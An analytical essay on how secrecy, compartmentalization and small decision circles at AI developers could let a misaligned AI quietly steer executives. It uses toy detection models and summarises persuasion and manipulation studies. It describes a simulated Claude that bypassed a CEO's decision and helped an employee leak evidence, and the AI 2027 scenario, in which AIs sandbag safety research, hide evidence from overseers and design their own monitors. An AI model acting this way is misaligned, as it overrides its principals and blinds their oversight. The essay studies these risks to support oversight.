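# How secrecy and small decision circles could amplify an AI's influence inside the company that builds it

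## How an AI's influence on a decision could go unnoticed

Companies that build advanced AI systems also use them to write code, plan and analyse experiments, and produce summaries for managers. The use of an AI system inside the company that built it is called internal deployment. It often begins before the public can use the system, and some systems are never released. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described an unreleased system called "Model 2". Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company was using it heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work (tasks that a system carries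 out over many steps on its own), and had no current plan to release it.

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues reserve the term for systems that only the developing organisation can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that do sensitive work inside the company but are also available outside it. They count any model that performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, evaluating other models, generating training data and maintaining core infrastructure. Neither group pays much attention to advice given to executives. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues don't list it as a privileged task, and Stix and colleagues mention misleading strategic advice to a company's leadership only in a footnote, among the threats they leave aside.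 Yet leaders do take advice from AI. Another footnote in Stix and colleagues' paper quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on his new way of working: "I think with AI and work with my colleagues."

An AI influences a decision when its advice, summaries, analyses or results affect what people decide, whether or not the system aims to do so. Most of this influence is harmless and is what the company wants from the system. It becomes a concern when the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals or follows tendencies its developer did not intend. Stix and colleagues explain that misalignment can arise because developers mistakenly reward the wrong behaviour in training, or because behaviour that looked right in training does not carry over to new situations.

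Developers also keep secrets, because rivals would copy their methods and spies would steal their models. They usually do this with methods familiar from military and intelligence work. Under a need-to-know rule, people get only the information their own tasks require. Compartmentalization divides a project so that each group sees its own part and few people see the whole. The organisation "reads in" certain people, meaning it formally admits them to the confidential project. The decision circle consists of the people who take part in a decision and see the grounds for it. These arrangements protect information, but they also leave fewer observers, meaning people who could notice that an AI has shaped a decision and could tell someone able to act.

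### How an AI's output reaches a decision

Imagine a developer whose leaders must decide whether a new model may run the company's training experiments with less human review.

The simplest way for an AI to influence a decision is through direct advice. Suppose the chief executive asks the company's current model for arguments and a recommendation, and the answer sways her. She knows she asked for advice, but she may not notice how it persuaded her. In the experiment behind *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI pushed a ranking that the researchers had assigned to it in advance. It used ordinary conversational methods that don't require false statements: anchoring (putting one option or figure in the person's mind first), comparing options selectively, framing the criteria, and repeating its justifications.

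An AI's influence is harder to spot when it comes from selecting or summarizing information. Suppose an assistant condenses forty pages of test results into one and leaves out two odd runs. Every sentence in the summary is true, but leaders who read only the summary can't tell that anything is missing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) calls the deliberate version "decision sabotage", in which a model has the chance to shape the information and ideas that reach important decision-makers and uses it to further its own interests. Anthropic discusses this mainly as a danger inside governments, where it takes some reassurance from its view that they use its models in more limited and restricted ways than Anthropic does. That reassurance doesn't apply to Anthropic's own use of its models.

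Research results can influence a decision before anyone has started to think about it. If AI systems ran the experiments on the new model, everyone later reasons from an error in the analysis as if it were fact. Anthropic's February report considers a model that tampers with a few well-chosen experiments to reverse their outcome. It also considers a model that gives false conclusions on questions where its judgment carries weight by default, even ones as small as what is causing a particular bug. Anthropic expects its monitoring to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results than in other parts of the research process. That seems right, because a plausible but wrong interpretation is harder for a reviewer to spot than a bad line of code. However, Anthropic tries not to rely too heavily on any single experiment and investigates a finding from more directions as more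 comes to depend on it, which would often catch a single skewed result.

An AI could also influence a decision through the options it drafts. Suppose someone asks the model for a decision paper, and the paper offers three options: approve now, approve with extra logging, or refuse. The leaders may argue fiercely over these three without noticing that the paper omits a fourth, which is to wait six weeks for outside tests.

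These routes lead into one another. The model's analysis goes into a summary, a manager edits the summary into a memo, and the memo reaches the meeting under the manager's name. The people at the meeting believe they are weighing a colleague's judgment, but they are also weighing the model's.

### Steering and slant

Some of this influence could be deliberate. Researchers use the word "scheming" for AI systems that covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals, and Stix and colleagues report that experimenters have seen incompetent forms of it in controlled settings. An AI that schemed competently inside a company would have strong reason to bias a decision about its own oversight. But in February 2026, Anthropic saw no dangerous, coherent goals in Claude Opus 4.6, then its main internal model, and rated the risk of catastrophe through sabotage "very low but not negligible".

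An AI can also influence a decision without having a goal. Chatbots tend to flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it. An executive who already favours approval would therefore get a fuller case for it, while her deputy, who has doubts, would get a fuller case against. This slant may not carry over into the decision. The same experiment found that talking to the chatbot made choices less polarised on average, and *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that donation decisions did not differ between people who received AI advice, human advice or no advice.

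Anthropic has drawn the line between intended and unintended harm differently in two reports. Its February report counts the "more innocent mistakes" that models make in high-stakes situations as part of the sabotage threat. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, excludes "honest mistakes" but includes the harmful side effects of misaligned actions. It also lists sycophancy among the behaviours that training could reinforce directly.

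If an AI leaves a paragraph out of a memo, the reader could hardly tell whether it did so to advance a hidden goal or to please the reader. An audit that searches a model for hidden goals could correctly find none and pass a system that still tells executives what they like to hear. Observers are useful against both problems because they can notice the effect on a decision without knowing the motive. However, a scheming system would save its efforts for moments when few people are looking. A flattering system doesn't hide what it does, but the person who would have to object is the one it pleases.

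### What an observer needs

To catch an AI's influence on a decision, an observer must see the AI's output, learn what was decided, have independent evidence to compare them with, and be able to reach someone who can act. At the imaginary developer, an engineer who knows that two test runs went badly can spot their omission from the summary only if she reads it. She can tell that the omission mattered only if she learns what the leaders decided and why. Her knowledge of the two runs is the independent evidence, and without it she would see nothing wrong with the summary. Even with all of that, she still has to reach someone with the power to reopen the decision.

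Independent evidence is the easiest of these to underrate, since it is tempting to think that a clever reader can simply tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) puts this into a formula. The paper compares two arrangements. In one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, the person and the AI judge separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Let p_H be the chance that a person judges correctly alone and p_AI the chance that the AI does. With the AI as advisor, the final decision is correct with probability

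p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × HR

Here HR is how often people who had it wrong accept correct advice, and FAR is how often people who had it right give way to wrong advice. The middle term covers the case relevant to a misaligned AI, in which the person was right, the system was wrong, and the outcome depends on whether the person holds out. In the tie-break arrangement, the factor (1 − FAR) becomes p_H, the accuracy of a second person whose judgment the model treats as independent. If people are right 70% of the time alone but give way to wrong advice half the time, the correct view survives in 50% of such cases under the advisor arrangement and 70% under the tie-break arrangement. The paper treats the advisor arrangement as the weaker performer and considers two possible reasons, that people take too little of the advice or that they cannot tell correct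 advice from incorrect advice. An observer who has only the AI's memo to go on is vulnerable to the second problem.

Secrecy interferes with each of these conditions in its own way.

Confidentiality stops people on a secret project from describing it, or any concerns about it, to colleagues outside, including the safety team if that team has not been given access. Regulators are in an even worse position. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or how companies use them, so they need information to conduct oversight that they could only compel through oversight. A company can create its own channels for this information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers an audit unit inside the developer, partly because external checks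 largely overlook internal use before release. Companies can also rely on ordinary staff reports, which Anthropic counts among its safeguards, though it says it has put only modest effort into evaluating their reliability and is not confident that every important category of bad behaviour would come to its attention.

Under compartmentalization, the people who see the AI's output are different from the people who see the decision. The engineers see what the model produced but never learn what it was for. The executives' staff see the final memo and the decision but don't know what the model left out, so both groups could truthfully report that nothing looked wrong.

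A small decision circle has less independent evidence. If ten executives have all read the same summary, they share one body of evidence, however much they argue. A wider group would probably include somebody who had run the tests or remembered a similar result from last year. Stix and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to an internal AI system: the whole company, selected teams, and a few people such as the leadership. They expect limited accountability and little to no meaningful oversight at the narrowest level, assuming strong non-disclosure rules.

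Compartmentalization is also a safety measure. Anthropic's February report lists it among the ways a developer could keep an AI from getting too many opportunities for sabotage, and Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access based on necessity. A system that cannot reach the training code cannot tamper with it. A company could in principle restrict what the AI can access without restricting what people may know, but in practice one set of permissions may well do both.

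### A rough model of the chance that someone notices

A toy calculation with invented inputs illustrates how much the number of observers can matter. The results are not an estimate for any company.

Suppose an AI has tilted one decision, and n people each meet all four conditions. Each notices the tilt with probability p, independently of the others. One person misses it with probability 1 − p, all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance that someone notices is

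1 − (1 − p)^n

The second column of the table gives the result for groups of 200, 25 and 10 when p = 0.02, meaning the tilt is subtle enough that one person in fifty would catch it. (Anthropic also happens to use 25 as a threshold. If fewer technical staff than that could see a model's behaviour, it would doubt part of its own risk assessment.) Each of the other two columns relaxes one assumption.

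| People who could notice | All independent | With a 30% chance of a shared blind spot | If only half of those who notice speak up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 69% | 87% |
| 25 | 40% | 28% | 22% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% | 10% |

Going from 200 people to 10 cuts the chance of discovery from near certainty to less than one in five, even though each person is as alert as before. The effect depends on p. If the tilt is crude enough that one person in five would see it, ten people catch it 89% of the time and the small circle does little harm. If only one in a thousand would see it, even 200 people catch it just 18% of the time. Having more people helps most between these extremes, when the influence is subtle but a careful reader could still notice it.

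Compartmentalization makes an AI's influence harder to notice than the number of people involved suggests. Suppose 20 of a company's 200 staff see the AI's advice, and 20 drawn at random from the same 200 see the decision. On average, two people see both (20 × 20 / 200), and in about one draw in nine, nobody does. If each person who sees both has a 2% chance of noticing the AI's influence, two such people give a 4% chance that someone notices. A circle of ten who see everything gives an 18% chance, even though the compartmentalized arrangement involves about 38 people. On this arithmetic, a company that wants to limit exposure would do better to give a few people full access than to spread partial access among many.

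Real overlaps may be larger than chance would produce, because someone like a chief of staff may well see both the advice and the decision. But the people who see both are often those who asked for the advice and then acted on it, so they have a stake in its having been good. The two groups could restore much of what the division took away by comparing notes, but need-to-know rules exist to prevent that.

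Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because colleagues share training, hopes for the project and a reading list. The 30% blind spot in the table is the chance that nobody at the company would recognise the flaw, and it caps the chance of discovery at 70% however many people look. AI tools could make the overlap worse. If staff check a summary by asking the same model whether it was fair, a hundred checks may be little more likely to find a problem than one. This overlap is the best argument for including some observers from outside the company, who at least have different blind spots.

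People also differ in their chances of noticing. The engineer with her own test data might have an even chance of catching the missing runs, while a lawyer reading the same page has almost none. One observer with a 50% chance is about as likely to catch the problem as a group of 34 observers with a 2% chance each. A small circle that keeps the engineer could therefore outperform a large one that drops her, and headcount alone can overstate or understate the chance that someone notices. Each person's chance may also depend on the size of the group, since adding observers can make each one less vigilant.

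People who notice the AI's influence must also tell someone. The last column shows the result if half of them do, which is equivalent to halving p. This reduces the chance that anyone speaks up fairly little in a group of 200, but much more in a group of ten. Half may be too high an estimate for junior employees who suspect, without proof, that an AI has deceived the chief executive, and whose non-disclosure agreements cover the whole matter.

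A small circle has a better chance of noticing an AI's persistent slant than the calculation suggests, because the calculation covers a single decision and the slant would affect many. Ten people who each watch twenty such decisions have 200 opportunities between them to notice it, which brings the chance of discovery back to 98% if those opportunities are independent. Anthropic uses similar reasoning about tampering with its research: catching even a small share of attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then look for the rest. This reasoning works when there are repeated attempts and time to undo the damage, but it helps much less with a decision that a company makes once and cannot easily reverse.

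## Experiments on AI advice and the people who take it

The toy calculation used an assumed rate for how often people notice an AI's influence, but researchers can measure this. Several teams have given people AI advice, recorded what they decided, and asked what they had noticed. Most participants were adults from online survey panels who decided alone and for small stakes, so the results apply only loosely to a company's leaders. Still, they suggest that an AI's influence is much larger when someone has given it something to promote.

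### Persuasion on instruction

The most direct evidence that AI can change people's minds comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

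The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then moved opinion by 9.7 points, 4.1 fewer than the AI systems.

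Speed and volume seem to explain most of the gap. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants couldn't tell accurate claims from false ones, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied. A leader who reads a long, fact-heavy brief from an AI may have similar trouble spotting false claims unless she has the time or the staff to check it.

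In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had chatted with the AI gave 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had chatted with a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months. This fading matters less when a decision is made quickly, such as when a board votes the same afternoon. The choice of participants is a better reason for caution in applying the results to executives. Participants were paid to talk to strangers, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller (5.4 points rather than 7.0) among people who knew more about the issue, as executives usually do about their own business.

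### Ordinary advice and flattery

The AI systems in those experiments were instructed to persuade. An AI that only answers a request for advice seems to influence people much less. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, some of the 572 participants acted as advisors, and the others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They gave the charity £25.8 on average after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, £28.3 after talking to another person and £30.4 with no advice, but chance could explain these differences. Yet they rated the AI almost a standard deviation more trustworthy than the human advisors.

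The model's own answers help to explain this. When the researchers asked it directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In conversation, the donations it suggested averaged £36.7, nearly the same as the human advisors' £35.9. Its advice had moved closer to what people were already inclined to do. The experiment is too small to settle the matter, because it could easily have missed a difference of a few pounds.

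In a trial with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*) found that 75% of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes said they had followed its advice. But following advice changes little if it resembles what the person already had in mind.

Flattery also had less effect than most experts expected. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports an experiment in which 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions from a set of thirty, ranging from investments to public policy. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided with or without talking to a chatbot. The chatbot drew people who leaned opposite ways closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 experts who made predictions had thought it would push people further in the direction they already leaned.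 A version instructed to flatter more was 59 percentage points likelier to raise an argument for the user's side than one against it. It drew the two sides together less, but still did not push them further apart than no chat did. The likely reason is that even a flattering chatbot tells people things they hadn't considered. On objective questions, the ordinary version made answers slightly more accurate.

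The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a study of 3,793 adults, reports that AI advice can reduce common decision biases, though this depends on the bias and on how the advice is presented.

Some evidence points the other way. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, that compared flattering and unflattering AI responses about personal conflicts. In one, people read a single response to a hypothetical dilemma, and in the other they discussed a conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds. Flattery made people less willing to repair the relationship. But the experiments measured stated intentions, and they compared one AI with another rather than with no AI.

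Together, these results suggest that a flattering assistant does harm mainly by correcting its user less than a blunter one would. Its agreement can also make the user less likely to accept correction from elsewhere. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help, and wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. They failed to take correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, but that rate rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer. An executive who has already heard an AI agree with her may be similarly hard to correct.

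### Hidden objectives

Anthropic tested as early as 2024 whether its models could steer human decisions. Some of the clearest recent results come from an online shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

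The last column of the table shows each participant's detection score, which is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias score zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
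| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a very large effect with all five models. The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the researchers could not distinguish this from no effect.

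The chatbots praised the sponsored books in nearly every conversation, but the best predictors of success were caveats about the other books and short, flat descriptions of them. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims. Because the models chose these tactics themselves, the link is only a correlation. Still, an AI could plausibly tilt a decision paper the same way, by describing the option it disfavours briefly and flatly and adding a warning.

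An AI's emphasis can shift a person's judgment even when the AI has no hidden objective. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered a question, read an AI's analysis and could then revise their answer. Their belief in the answer rose in 35.9% of cases, fell in 5.1% and did not change in the rest. A cue that the analysis stressed may have caused some of the revisions, judging by the reasons participants gave.

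*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI assistant could steer people toward choices that would hurt them. In hypothetical scenarios, 233 participants each chose among one good option and three harmful ones, with help from either a neutral assistant or one that secretly promoted a harmful option. In financial scenarios, about 61% of decisions moved to a harmful option with the manipulative assistant, compared with 28% with the neutral one (the paper's abstract gives 36% for the neutral assistant). In emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. Adding established psychological tactics to the manipulative assistant's instructions made almost no difference to these rates.

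The experimenters supplied the objective in both studies, so neither is evidence that a model inside a company has such an objective. The studies do suggest that a model with one would not need unusual skill to act on it.

### Who notices

In the shopping experiment, 22.3% of the people who met the persuasive chatbot said they had noticed bias, and 14.6% did when the chatbot hid its intent. Both figures are far above the 2% in the toy calculation, but they overstate how often an unprompted person would object, because participants were answering a survey question about bias and some of the suspicion was noise. About one person in ten reported bias even when the shop merely put sponsored books first, an estimate that comes from dividing the detection scores by the accuracy of those who reported bias. Most of the books these people named were not sponsored. People who noticed the open persuasion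 named the right books 80% of the time, so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious in the first place.

Telling participants the truth afterwards didn't change many of their choices either. Between 30% and 39% of them had kept their book rather than take a dollar. After the researchers explained the experiment, that share fell by about 5 points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot.

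In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, 13% of participants who used the basic manipulative assistant mentioned signs of ulterior motives, as did 29% of those who used the one with psychological tactics. The study did not ask about such motives directly. Most people called both assistants helpful.

Flattery may be harder to notice because people like it. Maier and colleagues found that the AI affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations, against 47% for human advisors, and that people who found an advisor more agreeable also thought it less manipulative. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices who solved problems with a chatbot largely failed to notice its sycophancy. But when participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) were asked to rate chatbots for sycophancy, they scored the very flattering ones 2.3 standard deviations higher than the less flattering ones. Those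 chatbots were built to differ sharply, but people apparently can see flattery when asked to look for it, which would favour giving a reviewer a specific question over asking her to stay alert.

A definite standard to check against also helps. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court judgments one legal requirement at a time. They relied on some wrong AI recommendations but caught most of the mistakes, and generally did better than either the AI or unaided people. Experience alone offers weaker protection. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for lay participants. Some of them would have been wrong without the AI, but people who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

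Readers have even less information for judging an AI's work when it appears under a colleague's name. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, and 11,091 others judged the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. With AI help, the writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more positive. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning of them. Other readers trusted the AI-assisted writers more, and found the writing more persuasive when the distortions were larger. If AI help has the same effects on business memos, a manager's signature is weak evidence that a memo gives her own view.

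### A warning to a simulated chief executive

Anthropic researchers ran a fictional scenario that more closely resembled work inside an AI company. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes how they placed Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, in an invented Anthropic safety team. It had access to staff messages, calendars and research files, and instructions to be helpful and honest and to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". The scenario led it to find conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a forthcoming Claude model.

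Atlas raised the problem with the team, then emailed a simulated version of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to make sure he had seen all the evidence. The simulated Amodei replied that he had reviewed it and would go ahead. Atlas told him it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee, Jenny, encouraged her to raise the matter outside the company, and helped her leak it.

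A good colleague would tell a chief executive about conflicting safety results, and an email that sets out all the results would inform him. The email would steer him if it left out a repeat test that the model had passed, or if it arrived an hour before the launch, when he had no time to ask anyone else. He could not tell from reading the email whether it was informing or steering him, and secrecy could keep him from talking to anyone who had seen the full results.

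Atlas appears to have informed the executive until he replied, but after that he had a false picture of what his own system was doing. Jenny learned something true and important, but Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, pointed out that much of the information that moved her to act came from the AI, so it is hard to say that the decision was entirely hers. This is a problem even if one approves of the leak, because the same method would work for an AI with worse judgment.

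The simulation is weak evidence about real offices. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and he suggested that Anthropic has an incentive to present AI as dangerous. This scenario did include both a cover-up and an instruction to the model to do the right thing. The simulation shows that a model can bypass a leader after he has refused, but it doesn't measure how often one would.

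### The missing experiments

None of these experiments followed senior leaders over months. The closest substitutes for leaders are trainees and role-players. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in a hypothetical targeting task, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) has online participants make forecasts as if they were city managers. Hackenburg and colleagues did follow up with their participants months later, but they measured the lasting effects of brief conversations. An executive who consults the same assistant every day might come to trust it too much, or she might learn its habits and allow for them.

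None of these experiments showed the same AI advice to circles of different sizes and counted how often somebody caught a fault. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) varies the number of AI advisers rather than the number of people. Alsobay and Rothschild (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, studied 281 live groups but varied who led the discussion. Their AI facilitator got the least active members to contribute more, so AI could sometimes leave a small circle better informed. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) cites a comparison of groups with individuals who used AI to assess the risk of reoffending. That study is closer to a test of circle size, but it concerns the people making the decision rather than observers around them.

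*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) has the closest test of adding an observer. Some participants learned that a member of the research team would review their use of AI. Being watched made them follow its recommendations less often, by 6.9 percentage points from a base of 79%, and get fewer answers right. But the reviewer looked only at how they used the AI, and offered no independent evidence about whether its advice was right.

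## The forecast of a secret AGI project

No experiment has tested AI advice inside a secret project, where a handful of people might rely on a system for months before anyone else learns it exists. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to reason through that situation in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an AI Futures Project essay. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he saw a good chance that someone would train one before the end of the decade.

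He guessed that the public typically hears of a leading capability about three to nine months after it first exists. During that gap, only a few teams in an internal silo, plus the leadership and security staff, would know what the newest systems could do. He expected the silo to need fewer people than earlier secret projects because the AI would do much of the research. He also expected leaders to lengthen the gap because they would fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder, and being shut down.

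A few dozen people would therefore have the job of working out whether the AI could be trusted. A similarly small group, made up of company leaders and selected officials from the executive branch, would be the only people reading their reports and deciding which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo lists some of the judgment calls this group would face:

- The legal, security and communications teams all want to use the AI for their own ends. Which uses should the leaders allow, and should anyone track who does what with it?
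- The AI has behaved well so far. Is it only pretending?
- A redesign might let people monitor the AI's high-level thoughts, but it would cost time and money, produce a weaker system, and perhaps not work. Is it worth it?
- The AI's own research reaches a conclusion that sounds crazy or is politically awkward. Should the company retrain it until it stops saying so, and whom should it tell?

The AI has a stake in most of these questions, since the answers determine how closely people watch it and whether they retrain it.

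Kokotajlo expected even badly intentioned project leaders to bring the White House into the circle, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. If the leaders had already told him about it and asked for help with security, he would see the whistleblower as a traitor. But the president would lack the expertise to judge the company's safety case (its argument that the system is safe), and he would hesitate to bring in many people who had it, so on this account the White House would add power to the circle but few people able to judge the system's safety.

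Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned AI that the small group believed was aligned. The group would want to believe it had not taken huge risks, and the AI might be hiding the problem or unaware of it. He gave rough probabilities for the possible outcomes in a footnote, but they are not much use because they add up to 95% and their labels don't match his list of outcomes. His conclusion depends on the premise that hurried, largely automated development would produce at least a few failures that the AI tries to conceal. If it produced only failures that show up in ordinary use, a few dozen competent people might well find them.

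### An adviser that needs no clearance

Kokotajlo remarks in his list of judgment calls that everyone with access would already be asking the system for advice, on everything from grand strategy to office politics. In a footnote about the White House, he calls each outside expert a leak risk. Together, these points suggest that the leaders of a secret project would rely on AI more than they would if the project were open, because secrecy makes human advice harder to get while AI advice stays easy to get. Kokotajlo doesn't connect the two points or draw this conclusion himself.

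If a chief executive wants a second opinion from a professor, the company must vet her, brief her on the secret project, and accept the risk that she might talk. The AI is easier to consult because it is already part of the project and may have seen all the files.

The toy formula for noticing an AI's influence also works for leaks. If each person who knows about the project has a 0.5% chance of leaking it (another invented figure), cutting the circle from 200 people to 10 reduces the chance of a leak from 63% to 5%. In the earlier calculation, the same cut reduced the chance that someone would notice the AI's influence from 98% to 18%. A security team would probably tell the leaders about the lower risk of leaks, but it's nobody's job to tell them that the AI's influence has also become harder to detect.

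The inference is open to doubt because leaders can still ask colleagues who are already in the circle. Secrecy makes only outside advice harder to get, though that is still a loss because outsiders have different blind spots.

An AI adviser could also cause a leak, as Atlas did in Anthropic's simulation. A careful company would have to test its AI for this, which is a kind of security clearance. But it could test one model and then run thousands of copies, whereas it has to vet each human expert separately.

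Easily obtained advice may also have little influence, and Maier and colleagues detected no effect of such advice on donations. A leader who is suspicious of the AI may discount what it tells her, at least on questions about its own safety.

This inference is a plausible but untested guess about incentives. A company could test it by using its own records to compare how often the same executives consulted outsiders and the AI before and after a project became secret.

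If the forecast is right, the effect could reinforce itself. A reader commenting on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* pointed out that an AI hiding its misalignment would want few people to know what it could do. It could steer leaders towards secrecy, even those who had planned to be open, and help them get out of earlier promises. Each step towards secrecy would leave those leaders with fewer people to consult besides the AI.

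### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors described such a project in detail in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario based on their best guess about the near future. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, as it develops a series of AI systems called Agents.

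The secrecy begins in January 2027 with Agent-2. Only the immediate team, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials and some Chinese spies know its full capabilities. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external deployment only, so the institute learns nothing about Agent-2.

In May, a defence contract requires everyone who works on the models to hold a security clearance. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathisers, who it fears might blow the whistle. Losing them does the company little harm because AI does so much of the work. Over the following months, Agent-3 begins to advise the leaders on strategy, including how to allocate resources and handle the government. They are wary at first, but defer to it more as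 its short-term advice proves good. The scenario has the same author as the essay, so it illustrates the inference without confirming it.

By September, Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily operations, including its cybersecurity, and it is misaligned. Agent-3, an older AI, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when testers add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal workings suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. The safety researchers write a memo, but the leaders consider the evidence circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

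Then a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. In the uproar, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers brief the committee, and other researchers and executives argue against them. The story splits into two endings at the committee's vote, which is 6–4 in both but with the majority on opposite sides, so two members changing their minds would turn one ending into the other.

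In the "race" ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, which has access to the company's messages and email. The committee still makes the decisions, but Agent-5 controls what its members know. It knows what evidence would make them stop, keeps that evidence from appearing, and supplies plenty that encourages trust. Agent-5 also designed much of the system that monitors it.

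Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the story, some people notice that its advice plays down arguments against its own interests, but they have only circumstantial evidence, and no one in power listens to them.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to reassess, and OpenBrain quickly vets and brings in several dozen outside researchers. This multiplies the project's expertise by five, which implies perhaps ten or fifteen people did the work before. The enlarged team isolates copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and asks each the same questions about its research. Because the copies can't agree on a story, they contradict one another, which gives the team the evidence it needs to shut Agent-4 down. The outsiders succeed because they have direct access to the AI and the expertise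 to ask awkward follow-up questions.

The committee later lets every member, along with their staff and AI assistants, read the logs of all the other members' AI conversations. The rule is meant to stop members from using the AI to plot against each other, but it would also let each member see whether the AI was giving the others different advice. Even so, the leaders in this ending come to depend on AI. The chief executive runs most of his decisions past a later model, and AI systems write most of the safety case and tests for the model after that.

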